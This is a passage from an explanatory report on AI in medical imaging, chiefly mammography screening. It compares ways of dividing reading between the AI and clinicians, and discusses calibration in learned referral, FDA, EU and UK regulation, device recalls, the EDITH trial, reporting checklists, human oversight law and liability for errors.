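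To judge whether the AI is wrong about a particular patient, a clinician needs its record on similar cases, because an overall accuracy figure such as 95% won't help her decide. The reviewers in the study by Sossavi and colleagues corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses, so a warning about false alarms over masses would be especially useful. The record should also cover images from the same make of machine. Only 0.9% of the images used to train the Google system came from Siemens machines. In the NHS study, the AI arm's sensitivity on Siemens images was 5.7 percentage points lower than the human arm's, though this difference is based on only 35 cancers.

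Showing clinicians the AI's confidence could help if it is well calibrated. When Guo and colleagues divided the lung cases into three groups by confidence, all 15 of the AI's errors were in the lowest group. The pathologists never saw the AI's confidence. If they had, they might have followed the AI more readily in the other two groups and checked it more carefully in the lowest. But in their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing confidence, so a hospital should test whether it helps before relying on it.

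Recording their own opinions before seeing the AI's output may also help clinicians. In that first reading, they can't overlook a cancer just because the AI failed to mark it. They and the hospital can also check later how often they changed their minds and whether they were right to. They may still dismiss correct flags, as the NHS readers did even though they looked at the mammograms before seeing the AI's boxes.

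Reviewers have to learn what happened to the patients to get better at judging the AI's flags. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman soon learns it was a false alarm, but a cancer the radiologist dismisses may take three years to appear, and the radiologist may never hear of it. NHS services already review interval cancers. They could add the AI's boxes from the earlier mammogram to these reviews and send each case to the people who dismissed the flag.

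Each reader would see few dismissed cancers, because they made up only 93 of the 5,283 arbitrations in the AI arm, or about one in 57. Services could pool these cases for teaching. They should also include correct dismissals, in a known proportion, because a reader who studied only the missed cancers would learn to recall almost everyone the AI flagged.

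## Dividing the work between AI and clinicians

A clinician who reviews an AI's results will correct some of its errors and overturn some of its right answers. A hospital can change how often each happens by choosing which cases she reviews, and whether she sees the AI's result before or after forming her own opinion. Breast screening programmes have tried several arrangements, which differ most in what happens to a cancer that the AI misses.

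### AI as the second reader

One person and the AI assess each mammogram independently. If neither finds anything suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If they disagree, an arbitrator looks at the mammogram with the first reader's opinion and the AI's marks. Arbitration can remove false alarms and confirm a cancer that only one of them found, but nobody looks again at a cancer that both missed.

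In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. Replacing the second radiologist with AI halves the routine reading, but some of the time saved goes to arbitration. When Kelly and colleagues simulated this arrangement on their NHS archive, reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%. The simulated gain in detection is probably too high, because the NHS panels in the companion study dismissed most of the extra cancers the AI flagged. A British trial is now testing the arrangement on 700,000 women at 30 screening sites, as Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*.

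De Vries and colleagues simulated a more cautious version using data from the women in GEMINI. The AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first reader not to recall the woman, so a second person still read every scan that the AI or the first reader had flagged. This would have cut human readings by 37% and recalls by 12%, without missing any cancer that routine screening had found. Letting the AI confirm recalls as well, at a stricter cut-off, would have cut readings by 44% but missed one cancer.

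### One reader or two, depending on the AI's score

ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* reports that in MASAI, one radiologist read each mammogram the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, with the AI's marks to help them. That came to about 115 readings per 100 women, compared with 207 in the standard group. These figures apparently include readings at consensus meetings. Without those, they would be about 108 and 200.

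A radiologist can still find a cancer that the AI scored low. But no colleague will catch what she misses, and an unmarked image may reassure her, as it seems to have done in the Nottingham eye-tracking experiment. The trial's interval-cancer results suggest that any such harm did not outweigh the benefit of the AI's marks.

### An extra look at scans that readers have passed

In GEMINI, readers saw the AI's result only if they had decided against a recall and the AI favoured one. Two or three senior readers reviewed each of the 1,345 flags. They dismissed over half of them after consulting earlier images. They recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers.

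The AI could not cancel a recall, so the two human readers could still catch a cancer that it missed. When it raised a false alarm, the senior readers had to do a short review, which sometimes led to a needless recall. The extra reviews raised the number of recalls by 11% and the number of readings by 6%, counting each review as one reading. Four of the 11 cancers they found had already been through ordinary arbitration, so a reader had suspected something and been overruled.

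Ng and colleagues tried the same arrangement earlier, in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023). The arrangement led to 24 more cancer diagnoses and 70 more recalls. In the pilots, the AI flagged about 11% of scans, more than the site could review. The site therefore chose a stricter cut-off for routine use, and the share fell to 7.4%.

A programme short of readers can offset the extra reviews by also using the AI as a second reader. GEMINI's main plan combined the extra look with the cautious version of second reading. It would have found 10.4% more cancers with almost the same number of recalls and 31% fewer readings, or 19% fewer if three people reviewed every extra flag. The AI couldn't process about a tenth of the mammograms, so the 31% saving would be nearer 28% across the whole programme. Only the extra look was used in real screening,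 and the rest of the calculation assumes that first readers would work just as well if the AI were often the only other reader.

### Normal tags and a safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The team included staff of Vara, which makes the AI.

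Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose between their usual software and a viewer with AI support. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their list of cases before opening the scan. It rated another 1.5% as highly suspicious, but the viewer showed this only if the radiologist judged the scan normal. An alert then showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. The AI gave no assessment of the remaining scans.

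This safety net appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which is probably too strong because the other radiologist may already have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many women had cancer among those whose alerts radiologists rejected.

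With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, so the concern about overdiagnosis applies here too.

PRAIM was not randomized, and some radiologists' habits biased the comparison against the AI. They used the AI viewer for scans tagged normal but switched to their usual software for the rest, which moved cancers into the comparison group. Before adjustment for this bias, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it. More than half of the estimated gain therefore depends on the adjustment.

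### AI reporting normal scans alone

If AI can reliably identify normal scans, a screening programme might stop having radiologists read them. Among the 154,891 women in PRAIM's AI group whose scans the AI tagged as normal, radiologists recalled 1,905 and found 20 cancers, or about 94 needless recalls per cancer. Each reading of a tagged scan took 39 seconds on average, so reading every one twice would take about 170 hours per cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving these scans unread would have cut reading by 57%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, with 15% fewer recalls.

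Results from the comparison group weaken the case for leaving scans the AI classes as normal unread. Readers in that group, who couldn't see the AI's tags, found 25 cancers among 107,164 such scans, with only about 45 needless recalls per cancer. Perhaps the tag made readers in the AI group less careful, although they recalled a slightly larger share of these women (1.2% against 1.1%). The radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain the difference. A programme willing to accept up to 60 needless recalls per cancer found would stop reading these scans if the true ratio were 94 to 1, but would keep reading them if it were 45 to 1.

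The newest trial, described in Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, tested the idea more directly. Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, compared two procedures on the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, scans that the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The AI procedure cut the reading workload by 63.6%. It raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, or roughly 31 more cancers in total, but it also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, or roughly 220 more recalls.

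The AI procedure missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a post by the AI's maker, ScreenPoint Medical. That is a difference of 43 cancers, but the detection rates imply 31, so the two sets of figures probably don't cover the same cancers. Every scan also had standard double reading, so no woman in the trial depended on the AI alone. The trial therefore can't show how quickly a programme would notice a fault once nobody was reading the low-risk scans.

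The cut-off determines how many scans with cancer go unread. In the 2019 study *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, leaving 47% of scans unread would have missed 7% of the cancers, and leaving 17% unread would have missed 1%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which AI could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That is less reading and a smaller share of cancers missed than at the 2019 study's 47% cut-off, but the two studies used different systems and different kinds of mammogram.

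| Arrangement | Human readings per 100 women, before arbitration | If the AI misses a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers, no AI | 200 | – |
| AI as second reader | 100 | One person may still find it |
| One or two readers by score (MASAI) | about 108 | At least one person may still find it |
| Extra look (GEMINI) | 212 | Two people may still find it |
| AI reports normal scans alone (Córdoba) | 73 | Nobody looks if the AI rated the scan low-risk |

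### Learned referral

Leibig and colleagues used past mammograms to test a system that abstains when its confidence is low. The AI decided the clearest cases and radiologists the rest. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives the results:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI for clear cases, radiologist for the rest | 89.8% | 94.4% |

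The AI and the radiologist together did better than the radiologist alone, even though the AI alone did worse, because the AI handled only the cases it was good at and left the rest to the radiologist.

A fixed confidence limit ignores how well the clinician would do on the same case. In learned referral, developers train the system on cases with known outcomes and recorded human decisions, so that it can estimate both error rates. It keeps a case only if

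AI's expected error < clinician's expected error.

Suppose a hospital has 800 clear scans and 200 difficult ones. The AI is wrong on 2% of the clear scans and 30% of the difficult ones, while the clinician is wrong on 4% and 15%.

| Who decides | Errors on clear scans | Errors on difficult scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Clinician decides everything | 32 | 30 | 62 |
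| AI keeps clear scans and refers difficult ones | 16 | 30 | 46 |

Referral gives the fewest errors, and the clinician has only 200 scans to read. But the system must estimate its own error rates accurately. If it puts its error rate on difficult scans at 10% when the true rate is 30%, it will keep those scans, because 10% is less than the clinician's 15%, and no clinician will see them. The total then rises to 76 errors, 14 more than if the hospital had never bought the system.

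If the system is underconfident and estimates its error rate on clear scans at 5%, it will refer every scan. The hospital then has 62 errors and saves no time, but patients are no worse off than before. Underestimating the system's accuracy is therefore safer than overestimating it. A well-calibrated system can become overconfident after the hospital changes scanners.

The estimate of the clinician's error can also be wrong, because it usually describes an average clinician, and the one on duty may be much better or worse at difficult scans. The rule also weights all errors equally. For screening, it should compare expected harm and give a missed cancer more weight than a needless recall.

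Sometimes neither the AI nor a pathologist can diagnose a slide reliably. Hetairos was right in 46% of its low-confidence cases in internal validation, and the five neuropathologists were right 30% of the time on average on a different set of slides. Referring an uncertain case to a pathologist who has only the slide might make the diagnosis worse. The hospital should order a molecular test instead.

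### The dispute over the last word

In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. They point out in Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that AI assistance does not always improve diagnosis. Rajpurkar's team had run a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the AI had a higher AUC than 78% of them, but that giving them its results produced no average improvement. If radiologists often overrule a more accurate system when it is right, requiring them to check every result lowers accuracy.

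One of the models Rajpurkar and Topol propose resembles learned referral. In it, AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and they work together on the rest (Radiology Business, *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*).

In the MASAI trial, at least one person read every scan. Jessie Gommers, the first author, told ScienceBlog that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". That is a fair reading, but because the trial never removed the human reader, it doesn't show that doing so would cause harm. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, also concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed for AI to replace radiologists. It covers publications only up to 2025, so it leaves out the Córdoba results.

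The disagreement is partly about timing. Rajpurkar suggests that independent bodies should certify such systems. He told the RSNA that "we're not there yet" with AI that could take over the full range of routine radiology.

Supporters of a human reader argue that someone has to answer for a missed cancer. Unlike software, a radiologist can explain her decision to a patient and can lose her licence. Defenders of separate roles can reply that a radiologist's signature means little if she has no real chance of noticing the error. In PRAIM, half of the readings of scans tagged normal took 16 seconds or less. They can add that it would be more honest to hold the hospital responsible for the arrangement and the cut-off it chose. That reply is convincing only if the hospital has accepted the responsibility and a harmed patient knows whom to approach.

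Rare failures are a stronger reason to have people read the scans too. Human readers make different mistakes from one another, but a software fault can affect thousands of scans in the same way. A person may also notice a problem nobody tested the AI for, such as another patient's images in the file. The usual reply is that people miss more cancers than the AI does, and a hospital can have someone read a random sample of the scans the AI has cleared.

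Checking a random sample of scans is a poor way to detect missed cancers because they are so rare. Readers in PRAIM's AI group found one cancer per roughly 7,700 scans tagged normal. If a fault tripled that rate, a random sample of 1,000 such scans would still contain no cancers about two times in three. The hospital would do better to watch for a sudden change in the share of scans the AI tags normal, though this would not reveal a fault that made the AI clear the wrong women without changing how many it cleared.

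Patients' preferences are another reason to keep clinicians involved. De Vries and colleagues designed GEMINI around the preferences of women who attend screening, with AI supporting human readers rather than replacing them. DenseBreast-info's *mammography ai screening tools comparative tables* lists patient preference alongside legal and ethical reasons why a radiologist always makes the final interpretation. Radiologists interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* also wanted AI to work under human supervision.

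People's preferences may change if they learn how accurate each option is, or that the alternative to AI is a long wait. Only 93 of the 17,421 women who attended during GEMINI opted out, but this is weak evidence of whether women would accept AI working alone, because every woman still had two human readers. A programme could let women choose a human reading if it kept enough trained readers.

On present evidence, the main reason to have a person read every screening mammogram, more than the number of cancers people find among scans the AI calls normal, is that a fault in the AI would take a long time to notice. This is a good reason to keep human readers for now, but it would weaken if follow-up showed few interval cancers among women whose scans the AI had cleared.

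### Choosing an arrangement

A hospital can start by identifying what information the clinician has that the AI lacks, and the reverse. Mia's flags needed human review because the senior readers had earlier images and Mia did not. Giving an AI earlier images may not replace that review, since they made no significant difference to the AUC of the AI in the Norwegian study. The clinician may also know about a lump or a family history. When the clinician has no additional information, as with a mutation that nobody can see on a slide, human review adds little and a laboratory test should check the result.

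Whether an error can be corrected also matters. If an AI wrongly flags a scan, a senior reader can dismiss the flag in half a minute, and if a woman is recalled needlessly, the clinic can reassure her within weeks. If the AI wrongly clears a scan, the cancer may keep growing until the next screening round. It is therefore safer to let an AI add a review than cancel one. A pathologist should confirm an AI's diagnosis before a surgeon relies on it to remove an organ, because the operation cannot be reversed.

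The hospital should then ask how soon it will learn whether the AI was right. A methylation test can show within about two weeks that Hetairos was wrong, which is soon enough to correct a provisional diagnosis and notice a run of errors. In screening, a cancer that the AI cleared may not appear for three years, and by then the programme may have cleared hundreds of thousands of other scans. Before people stop reading the scans that the AI calls normal, the programme should record which ones it would have cleared while people still read them all, and follow the women concerned until the next screening round. It could then leave only the lowest-scoring scans unread, and raise the cut-off as the results come in.

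## What regulators require before and after use

A company normally needs a regulator's permission to sell an AI system that reads medical images. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared DeepHealth's mammography tool, Mammo Dx, according to AuntMinnie (2026). Clearance lets DeepHealth sell the tool for a stated use and means the FDA judged it about as safe and effective as an earlier product. A hospital that buys the tool still has to choose a cut-off for flagging images from its own machines, decide who reviews the flagged images, and find out whether its patients benefit.

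### How a product reaches the American market

A device described as "cleared" has normally gone through the 510(k) route, named after a section of American law. The manufacturer compares its product with a device already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new product less safe or effective, or raise new kinds of safety questions.

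If no predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can take the De Novo route and show that the product is safe and effective in its own right. Other companies can then use that product as a predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the most evidence.

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to the technology firm IntuitionLabs. The true total is probably higher, because the FDA finds these devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

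| Route | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| PMA | 21 | 1.3% |

The 510(k) route is also faster. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* gives a median of 170.5 days for ordinary 510(k) applications in the second quarter of 2026, while the two De Novo applications took 328 and 485 days.

Comparing each product with the last can let small losses add up. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 90%, and each of four successors is two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate but still counts as equivalent. The fourth would have a sensitivity of 82%. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, add that many predicates never had rigorous clinical testing.

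For software that helps readers detect and diagnose suspicious areas in images, the FDA requires evidence that readers do better with the software than without it. Manufacturers usually get this evidence from a reader study on past cases, which can't show how many women a clinic will recall or whether they will live longer.

In October 2025 a petition asked the FDA to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage software from 510(k) review. The FDA refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale (Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). It also rejected manufacturers' own monitoring as a substitute for review before sale. This seems right, because a screening service can take a long time to notice a loss of sensitivity.

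Manufacturers can get approval for some software updates in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what harm they might do. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Guidance Eases Burden for AI-Enabled Medical Device Changes* (2025) reports that the final guidance on these plans came out in December 2024. Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the manufacturer can release versions that follow it without a new application, so a hospital may receive a version that the FDA has never examined. The hospital should ask whether a plan exists, what it allows and how much notice the manufacturer will give, so that it has time to test the new version on its own cases.

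### The evidence behind authorized devices

Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025 and linked 34 of them to registered trials. Of those 34 devices, 12 had posted results, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and only three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. In radiology, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial.

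These numbers are too low because the researchers counted only trials that the FDA's summaries linked to. The meta-analysis of AI in colonoscopy described earlier pooled 44 randomized trials, at least some of them on products sold in the United States. Four of the 34 trials were retrospective, although the abstract calls them all prospective. The study is better evidence of how little a buyer can learn from the FDA's public documents than of how little research exists. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean the FDA's oversight was poor.

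Some devices, such as software that measures a nodule, can reasonably go on sale after good accuracy tests, without a trial of patients' survival. The lack of a trial matters more for a system that changes who gets a cancer diagnosis, because accuracy tests can't reveal overdiagnosis.

### Recalls

Two studies have counted the AI devices that manufacturers later recalled. A recall may remove a product from use or only require a correction, such as a software fix.

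| | Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recall events within a year of clearance | Median of 15 months from authorization to recall |

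Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (uncertainty range 1.6 to 4.7). The newer study, by Ren and colleagues, gives weaker support for this link. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other features, the researchers estimated the one-year recall risk for a typical device at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Device type mattered more, with manufacturers recalling 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of standalone software.

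A low recall rate is weak evidence of diagnostic accuracy. Staff notice quickly when a machine stops working, but they may not notice for years that a system has begun to miss more cancers. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues and accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. These companies may also sell more units, which would give users more chances to find a fault.

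### The European Union

To sell Mammo Dx in the European Union, DeepHealth would need a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. An independent organization called a notified body must assess most diagnostic software and its clinical evidence. The manufacturer must then keep collecting data on how the software performs in use.

The EU's AI Act adds duties to those in device law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI devices that need assessment by a notified body automatically count as high-risk. Industry associations wanted device law alone to cover them, and the European Parliament proposed a version of this, but the final compromise kept both sets of rules.

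The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amends the AI Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it delays the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For standalone systems in fields such as employment and education, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027.

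If a manufacturer lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. In 2029 a hospital could be choosing between two CE-marked systems, only one of which has met those requirements. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to put off improvements.

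The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the manufacturer must state in the instructions, but it sets no minimum figure. Training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the patients and settings the product is meant for. A hospital with Siemens machines could cite this requirement to question a system like Google's, which was trained on very few Siemens images.

Some of this may change again before 2028. The European Commission can limit requirements that duplicate device law, and in December 2025 it proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI.

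Hospitals and manufacturers have a separate duty to support AI literacy. They must take measures to help staff understand the AI systems they use, but no one has to reach a particular level of understanding.

### The United Kingdom and the EDITH trial

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK and still accepts many products with a CE mark. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents.

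Permission to sell an AI system doesn't bring it into NHS breast screening. The UK National Screening Committee makes recommendations on major changes to screening programmes (*Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, 2021). The committee reviewed AI for mammograms in 2021 and found too little good evidence to recommend it. In May 2023 the committee invited researchers to apply to lead a prospective study.

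The EDITH trial should supply much of the missing evidence. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each centre uses one AI system, chosen at random from those in the trial. The researchers also assign each clinic day at random to one of three procedures:

| Procedure | Who reads the mammogram |
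|---|---|
| Standard | Two people |
| AI as second reader | One person, then the AI |
| AI first | One person if the AI rates cancer unlikely, two if it rates cancer likely |

People arbitrate disagreements. When the AI reads the images first, the readers know its result, and a very high score always leads to arbitration. If the AI can't read a woman's images, two people read them, but the researchers still count her in her assigned group, so the results will include the AI's failures, as a hospital's own results would.

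The trial will compare cancer detection and recall rates. The researchers consider one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women a meaningful gain and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. With 220,000 women in each group, that would mean 220 more cancers detected and at most 440 more recalls. The recall limit, equal to 0.2 percentage points, is far stricter than the five-point margin for specificity in the archive study of Google's system.

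The registry entry doesn't make clear whether the trial has to show a gain of any size in detection or a gain of at least one cancer per 1,000. To rule out a gain smaller than one per 1,000, the trial would have to measure a difference of about 1.5 per 1,000, slightly more than the 1.4 in MASAI.

The main analysis will also come before the interval cancers are known, so a positive result could partly reflect overdiagnosis. The final analysis will come after a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up. If interval cancers are as common as in the NHS archive, each group will have about 640, which would give the trial roughly a 60% chance of confirming a 12% reduction, the difference measured in MASAI.

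EDITH started later than planned. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave a start date of April 2025, and the registry entry later gave May 2026. Recruitment has begun at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first site, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The researchers expect to enrol the last women in November 2028, so hospitals will have to make decisions without the results for several years.

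### What a reporting checklist can reveal

Researchers have agreed on checklists of what a paper about medical AI should report. Each fits a different kind of study.

| Kind of study | Checklist | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against a reference standard | STARD-AI | Google's system on the NHS archive |
| Building or testing a model that estimates the probability of a disease or outcome | TRIPOD+AI | A breast cancer risk model |
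| Early, small-scale use with real patients | DECIDE-AI | A limited start at one hospital |
| Randomized trial | CONSORT-AI | MASAI |

Under CONSORT-AI, for example, authors should report the software version, how they handled poor or missing images, and how the AI's output contributed to decisions. A missing item doesn't prove that the researchers neglected the problem, but it gives the buyer a question for the manufacturer. Without the version, she can't tell whether the results apply to the product on sale. If the paper omits the number of images the AI failed to read, the reported accuracy may cover only the easier ones. If it doesn't explain how the cut-off was chosen, the researchers may have fitted it to the test cases. If the manufacturer can't supply the missing information, the hospital should treat the point as untested.

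Gaps in reporting are common. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical studies for 13 of 43 recalled devices, and details of the study's design for only four of them. In the analysis by Abulibdeh and colleagues, 23 of the 34 trials reported no results for subgroups.

A complete report can still describe a weak study. The SCARLET-1 prostate study published its main measure in detail beforehand, but a program that flagged nobody would have passed it.

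### Human oversight in law

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article, nor the rest of the Act, requires evidence that the overseer improves the decisions, though a notified body could ask about this when it assesses the manufacturer's risk management. A hospital could meet both articles with an arrangement like the one in the lung pathology trial, where pathologists using the AI were right less often than the AI alone.

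Article 14 also says overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't mention the opposite error of keeping a wrong diagnosis when the AI is right, which was far more common in the same trial.

American rules come closer to requiring evidence, but only about whether the AI improves the reader's decisions. Regulators could also require evidence on whether the reader improves the AI's decisions. This would take little extra work, because a reader study already has people read the same cases with and without the AI. The manufacturer would only have to add the AI's score on its own.

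Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy, such as stopping a system after a faulty update. But stopping a system doesn't require a person to approve every result, so the need for it is no reason to assume that such approval makes patients safer.

### Who answers for an error

A regulator's permission to sell a system doesn't determine who is responsible when it harms a patient. A court will usually ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. If she missed an obvious tumour because the AI hadn't marked it, the AI's error is unlikely to excuse her. The hospital may also be responsible if it skipped local testing or gave her too little time to check the results. In England the patient would normally claim against the NHS trust that employs her.

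A clinician who rejects a correct flag faces a different problem, because the hospital has a record of the flag. Most of the dismissals in the NHS arbitration study were correct, but only a wrong one would come before a court. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave mock jurors cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. More jurors sided with the patient when an AI had found the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. Clinicians should therefore record why they dismissed a flag, for example, that the area looked the same three years earlier.

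The patient may also have a claim against the manufacturer. In the United States, premarket approval blocks many such claims under state law, but 510(k) clearance generally doesn't. The Supreme Court reasoned in 1996 that the 510(k) process focused on equivalence, not safety. In the EU, a new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes it too hard to prove. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

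It is still unclear when a wrong result counts as a defect. A system with a stated sensitivity of 90% will miss one cancer in ten even when it works as described. Courts have had little chance to decide whether a doctor acts reasonably if she overrules a system that is usually more accurate than she is, or if she follows it against her own judgement. The question is harder if a screening programme lets AI clear scans without a clinician reading them, because the court then has no clinician's decision to judge. A hospital that allows this should state in advance that it accepts responsibility for missed cancers, and its contract should specify which failures the manufacturer will pay for.
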